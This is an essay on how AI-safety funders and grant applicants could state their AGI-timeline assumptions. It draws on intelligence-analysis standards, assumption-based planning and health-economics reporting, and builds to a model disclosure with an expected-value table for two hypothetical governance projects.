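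One of Muehlhauser's examples is a timeline from Open Philanthropy, which had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more "with moderate robustness", and at 1% or more "with high robustness". He explains that Open Philanthropy used numbers because this forecast was a key premise in the case for prioritising AI risk. A sceptic can use the second figure to ask whether the case would still hold at 1%.

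In a report on which animals are conscious, Muehlhauser told readers that he had held his four main philosophical assumptions before he began, so that they wouldn't think the research had led him to them. A similar disclosure would suit groups whose members joined because they already expected AGI soon.

The guide covers what might change the author's mind, but not what the recommended work is worth to a reader who already disagrees. An agenda could therefore follow all three recommendations and still leave out its conditional values.

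### What funders disclose and what they ask

Coefficient Giving follows part of its own advice. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its grantmaking in those areas writes that many experts think transformative AI may arrive sooner than they had expected, "potentially within the next few years". The writer's own timelines have also shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, AI companies' revenue growth and daily experience with the tools. The piece makes clear whose belief this is and includes some of the reasons for it, but gives no probability or threshold.

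The same statement says that most of the work is worth doing even under long timelines, but it doesn't identify the rest. Since Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety this year, the rest could amount to hundreds of millions of dollars. Its team structure is more informative. One team, which Claire Zabel launched last year, works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while the other AI teams hedge across timelines.

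Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals use longer horizons. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January, warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm "soon (e.g. in the next 15 years)". Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* says only that transformative progress is possible in "the coming decades". These statements are compatible, since they concern different events and none of them is a full forecast. But someone hoping to fund the inspectorate could conclude from the first statement that it would open too late and from the last that there is plenty of time.

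The governance call offered money for research on timelines and takeoff speeds, and listed reasoning transparency among the signs of good judgment it looked for in applicants. It didn't ask them what timeline their own plans assumed. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind, its new programme for people founding AI safety organisations, doesn't ask this either, although it warns founders that experts in the field "disagree on fundamental assumptions".

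Other funders build a timeline into their criteria. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, which closed in October, scores proposals on "Feasibility within short AGI timelines" and gives priority to those with concrete results in one to three years. In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) invites a range of assumptions about the next two to five years but is less interested in advanced capabilities that may take much longer. Stating these preferences at least saves applicants time, since anyone proposing the inspectorate can see that Foresight would probably mark it down, however valuable inspections might be in 2040. But a funder that screens by timeline seldom sees the projects that could persuade it to choose a longer one.

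Some of these calls also describe scenarios. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research described two that worried it. In one, AI agents near human level do important work, and in the other, AI improves far beyond human level. It told applicants that it might ask them to connect their proposals to these concerns. In *RFP*, a Coefficient Giving call on global health, Mousa (2026) describes several possible futures, from decades of medical progress within a few years to poor countries losing the service jobs that might have made them richer. She doesn't expect applicants to determine which will happen.

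The Transformative AI Fund, a small fund that EA Funds launched this year, gives the most useful guidance to donors who disagree with its assumptions. Its launch announcement says donors should want to support early-stage projects, and should believe that new organisations must exist before a large increase in funding arrives and that most grants will achieve little while a few succeed enough to justify the rest. It adds that disagreement "might be a good reason not to donate to us". These premises are about philanthropy, and the announcement gives no date for AGI, but a timeline could be added to them in one line.

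### How 80,000 Hours announced its bet

An organisation has to explain its assumptions more fully when it changes strategy than when it calls for proposals, because it has to justify what it will stop doing. In March 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to AGI. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but it now thought AGI was plausible by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also saw a chance to influence the outcome before laws and norms were in place.

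80,000 Hours said it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI, and acknowledged that those areas would become more neglected. It said that people with different views on timelines or risk might object, as might people who preferred the old, broader strategy whatever they thought about AI. It called the change a bet that might not succeed, and suggested that others set up careers advice on subjects it was leaving, such as nuclear security. A reader who expected AGI in 2060 could therefore see why to look elsewhere for advice, and what kind of advice service they could start.

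The premise itself was vaguer, because "plausible" could mean 10% or 60% and the announcement didn't define AGI. The charity had a definition (AI that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks) but had cut the footnote containing it for brevity. A staff member supplied the definition after a reader objected that the version of the announcement on a discussion forum cited forecasts of a different milestone. A form with a space for the definition would have prevented that exchange.

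80,000 Hours also planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong. A commenter, untanglerfish, asked it to make these signs specific and public, for example by promising to return to its broader work if AI investment fell below a stated sum or models failed a stated benchmark by 2030. The request is fair, but if the strategy is mistaken, a test due in 2030 would come too late to prevent most of the wasted effort, so yearly tests would be better.

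### Intelligence analysis

After American intelligence agencies made mistakes before the attacks of September 2001 and wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, Congress demanded better standards of analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, responded in 2007 with Intelligence Community Directive 203, which includes a formal rule on assumptions.

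The revised directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), tells analysts to separate their information from their assumptions and conclusions. They should state an assumption explicitly when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the information, explain what follows if it proves wrong and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change their judgment. Muehlhauser's guide lacks the instruction to explain what follows if an assumption is wrong. For the inspectorate, that instruction would produce something like: "We assume that transformative AI does not arrive before 2032. If it does, this project will be worth about a tenth as much."

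ODNI also defines probability words. "Likely" means 55–80% in its standard and at least 66% in the IPCC's, so an event with a 60% chance is "likely" only under ODNI's. According to the National Intelligence University, however, agencies struggled to apply the directive because it required them to report confidence levels without defining them, and analysts used the term inconsistently. A funder who asked for "your AI timeline" without requiring respondents to name a milestone would get similarly inconsistent answers.

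Researchers have tested whether readers can apply the standards consistently. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, gave 15 people with experience marking essays a scoring guide based on the directive and asked them to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Even after two hours of training, individual raters agreed poorly. Scores averaged over several raters had good to excellent reliability, and the paper recommends at least three raters per report. A companion study, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, argues that training can substantially improve agreement and that novices' ratings correlate at least moderately with experts' ratings.

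Neither study tested whether following the rules makes analysts more accurate. This matters a little less to funders than to most readers, because a disclosure can help a funder choose between projects by showing that the authors' forecast differs from the funder's, even if writing the disclosure didn't improve the forecast.

### Planners and health economists

RAND researchers led by James Dewar developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Planners begin with an existing plan and look for the assumptions it can't do without, which Dewar calls load-bearing. They then ask which of these are vulnerable, meaning plausible events could make them false within the plan's lifetime. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose shaping actions to make its failure less likely, hedging actions to prepare for that failure, and signposts to warn of it.

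One of the inspectorate's load-bearing assumptions is that its inspectors will start work before transformative AI arrives. A signpost that this assumption is failing might be a company reporting that AI now runs its research without human direction. To make the assumption more likely to hold, the negotiators could arrange voluntary inspections while countries ratify the treaty. The emergency protocol is the obvious hedge in case the assumption fails. A funder that can afford both the inspectorate and the protocol could therefore treat them as parts of one plan instead of as rival projects.

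Planners can use the method without assigning probabilities, since they only have to agree that an assumption could plausibly fail. This makes it attractive to groups such as GovAI and IAPS, whose staff may not share a forecast. But without probabilities, a funder with one grant to make can't use it to choose between the plan and the hedge. The evidence for the method comes mainly from its use on real plans, and these case histories don't show how well the planners would have done without it.

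Health economists' recommendation on whether a health service should buy a new drug can depend on how long they assume its benefits last. Under CHEERS 2022, a 28-item checklist by Don Husereau and colleagues, they should report the time horizon, the alternatives they compared, the structure of any model, and its input values and their ranges. They should also describe how uncertainty about these choices affects the findings. They usually do this with a sensitivity analysis, in which they change an input and see whether the recommendation changes.

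A hip replacement can look expensive over two years and cheap over twenty, and the inspectorate's value also depends on the time horizon. CHEERS, the reporting checklist for health economic evaluations, covers only reporting, so a poor study can satisfy every item, and complete reporting doesn't guarantee that ministries make better decisions. But an official who doubts one input can check whether it changes the result, which few AI governance agendas allow.

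### A model disclosure

These rules suggest standardising the questions but letting authors choose the milestone, much as ODNI applies the same standards to every report "in a manner appropriate to its purpose". A single milestone for everyone would distort many answers, because small changes in its wording produce very different dates. Open Philanthropy cites a 2023 survey in which machine learning experts gave AI a 50% chance of fully automating all tasks by 2048, but all occupations only by 2120. An author whose project depends on the first event learns nothing useful from forecasting the second. Within one funding round, a funder could still name a common milestone to make proposals comparable.

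A disclosure for Project A, the inspectorate, and Project B, the emergency protocol, could read as follows.

> By transformative AI we mean AI that doubles the worldwide pace of scientific and technological progress. If nobody deliberately slows AI development, we see a 70% chance of it before 2032. If it comes by then, we see a 50% chance of a fast takeoff, in which a software feedback loop takes AI from human level to far beyond it within a year. If it comes later, we see a 25% chance of a fast takeoff. These are the two authors' estimates as of December 2026, and our colleagues haven't adopted them. We recommend Project B, an emergency protocol, over Project A, an international inspectorate. We would switch to A if we put the chance of arrival before 2032 below 58%.

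| Our rough guess of each project's worth | Before 2032, fast takeoff | Before 2032, slow takeoff | Later, fast takeoff | Later, slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Inspectorate | 0 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| B: Emergency protocol | 8 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The text answers the five questions in order, and the table completes the last answer. A longer version could include one of Dewar's signposts, such as what the authors would expect to see by the end of 2028 if they were right.

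Suppose a foundation rejects the authors' scenario. It sees only a 20% chance of transformative AI before 2032, and a 10% chance of a fast takeoff whenever it comes. It keeps the authors' table and uses its own probabilities. Arrival before 2032 then makes the inspectorate worth 1.8 on average, and later arrival makes it worth 11.2, so its expected value is

0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 11.2 = 9.3.

The same calculation gives 2.8 for the protocol. The foundation should fund the project that the authors ranked second, and it can reach this conclusion without deciding who is right about AI.

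It can also check how far to trust the table. The inspectorate would still lead if its ratings were three times too high in every column. The paper's own recommendation, the protocol, is less robust. On the paper's probabilities, it leads the inspectorate by 5.1 to 3.7, so it would fall behind if the inspectorate's ratings were about a third too low.

A funder who expects no transformative AI this century needs a column that the table lacks. Even then, the protocol might help with an ordinary cyberattack. This funder can ask for two more numbers, or conclude that neither project was designed for that scenario and spend the money elsewhere.

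### Would authors fill it in honestly?

A disclosure belongs in the full proposal, after the funder has rejected the weakest ideas, because it takes time and space. Coefficient Giving suggested that applicants to its governance call spend no more than an hour on the first form and expected a full proposal to take two to six hours. Eight considered guesses about conditional value could use up much of that time. The model disclosure would also fill about 40% of the 300-word expression of interest that Open Philanthropy requested for its technical call.

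Muehlhauser himself warns against asking for too much. His extreme example is a malaria charity review with 125 endnotes by GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public. He thinks most analysts shouldn't try to match it. In *How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Open Philanthropy likewise decided that it should not aim to explain nearly all of its reasoning. Writing a paragraph and a table takes far less work than that, and authors who have chosen one project over another have already done some of the thinking.

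Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Once a form is compulsory, applicants learn what a good answer looks like, and AI can now write one in seconds. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out Project Tailwind submissions that its systems flag as AI-generated, but such a filter can't detect whether applicants believe their own answers. The table helps a little, because the recommendation and the break-even probability must follow from it. A grantmaker can check the arithmetic, then change a probability in an interview and ask what the applicant would do. Judging whether the guesses are reasonable takes more people. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three raters, whereas a typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only two people, including the one who investigates it.

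The numbers would be guesses, since nobody has measured what an inspectorate would be worth in 2035. The national security professionals who had to put numbers on their judgments became more overconfident, and a grantmaker might forget that a figure such as 12 began as a guess. Muehlhauser handled this problem well when he estimated that a better way of measuring sleep would cost $2–20 million to develop. He told readers that his cost figures came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. Authors who dislike even that much precision can use high, medium and low. Leaving the cells empty wouldn't remove the guesses, because ranking two projects already requires some view of what each is worth.

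The strongest objection is that applicants will adopt the funder's premises. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 but needs a grant from Foresight has a good reason to write 2029. Coefficient Giving told applicants for governance grants that it expected many strong applicants to disagree with its staff, but also that familiarity with its perspective would probably improve their chances. Cautious applicants will give more weight to the second statement. If enough applicants adopt the funder's timeline for this reason, the funder will mistake their agreement for independent support.

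A funder can reduce this pressure by asking applicants what their project would achieve in different scenarios, without asking them for a forecast. The scenarios might be transformative AI in 2029, in 2040 or not before 2060. Applicants usually know more than the funder about how long their project will take and what could delay it, and the funder can supply the probabilities of the scenarios. Applicants could still exaggerate what they would achieve in the scenario they think the funder cares about most. To catch that, the funder could ask a reviewer with no stake in the grant to answer the same questions, and then question the applicant about the answers that differ most.
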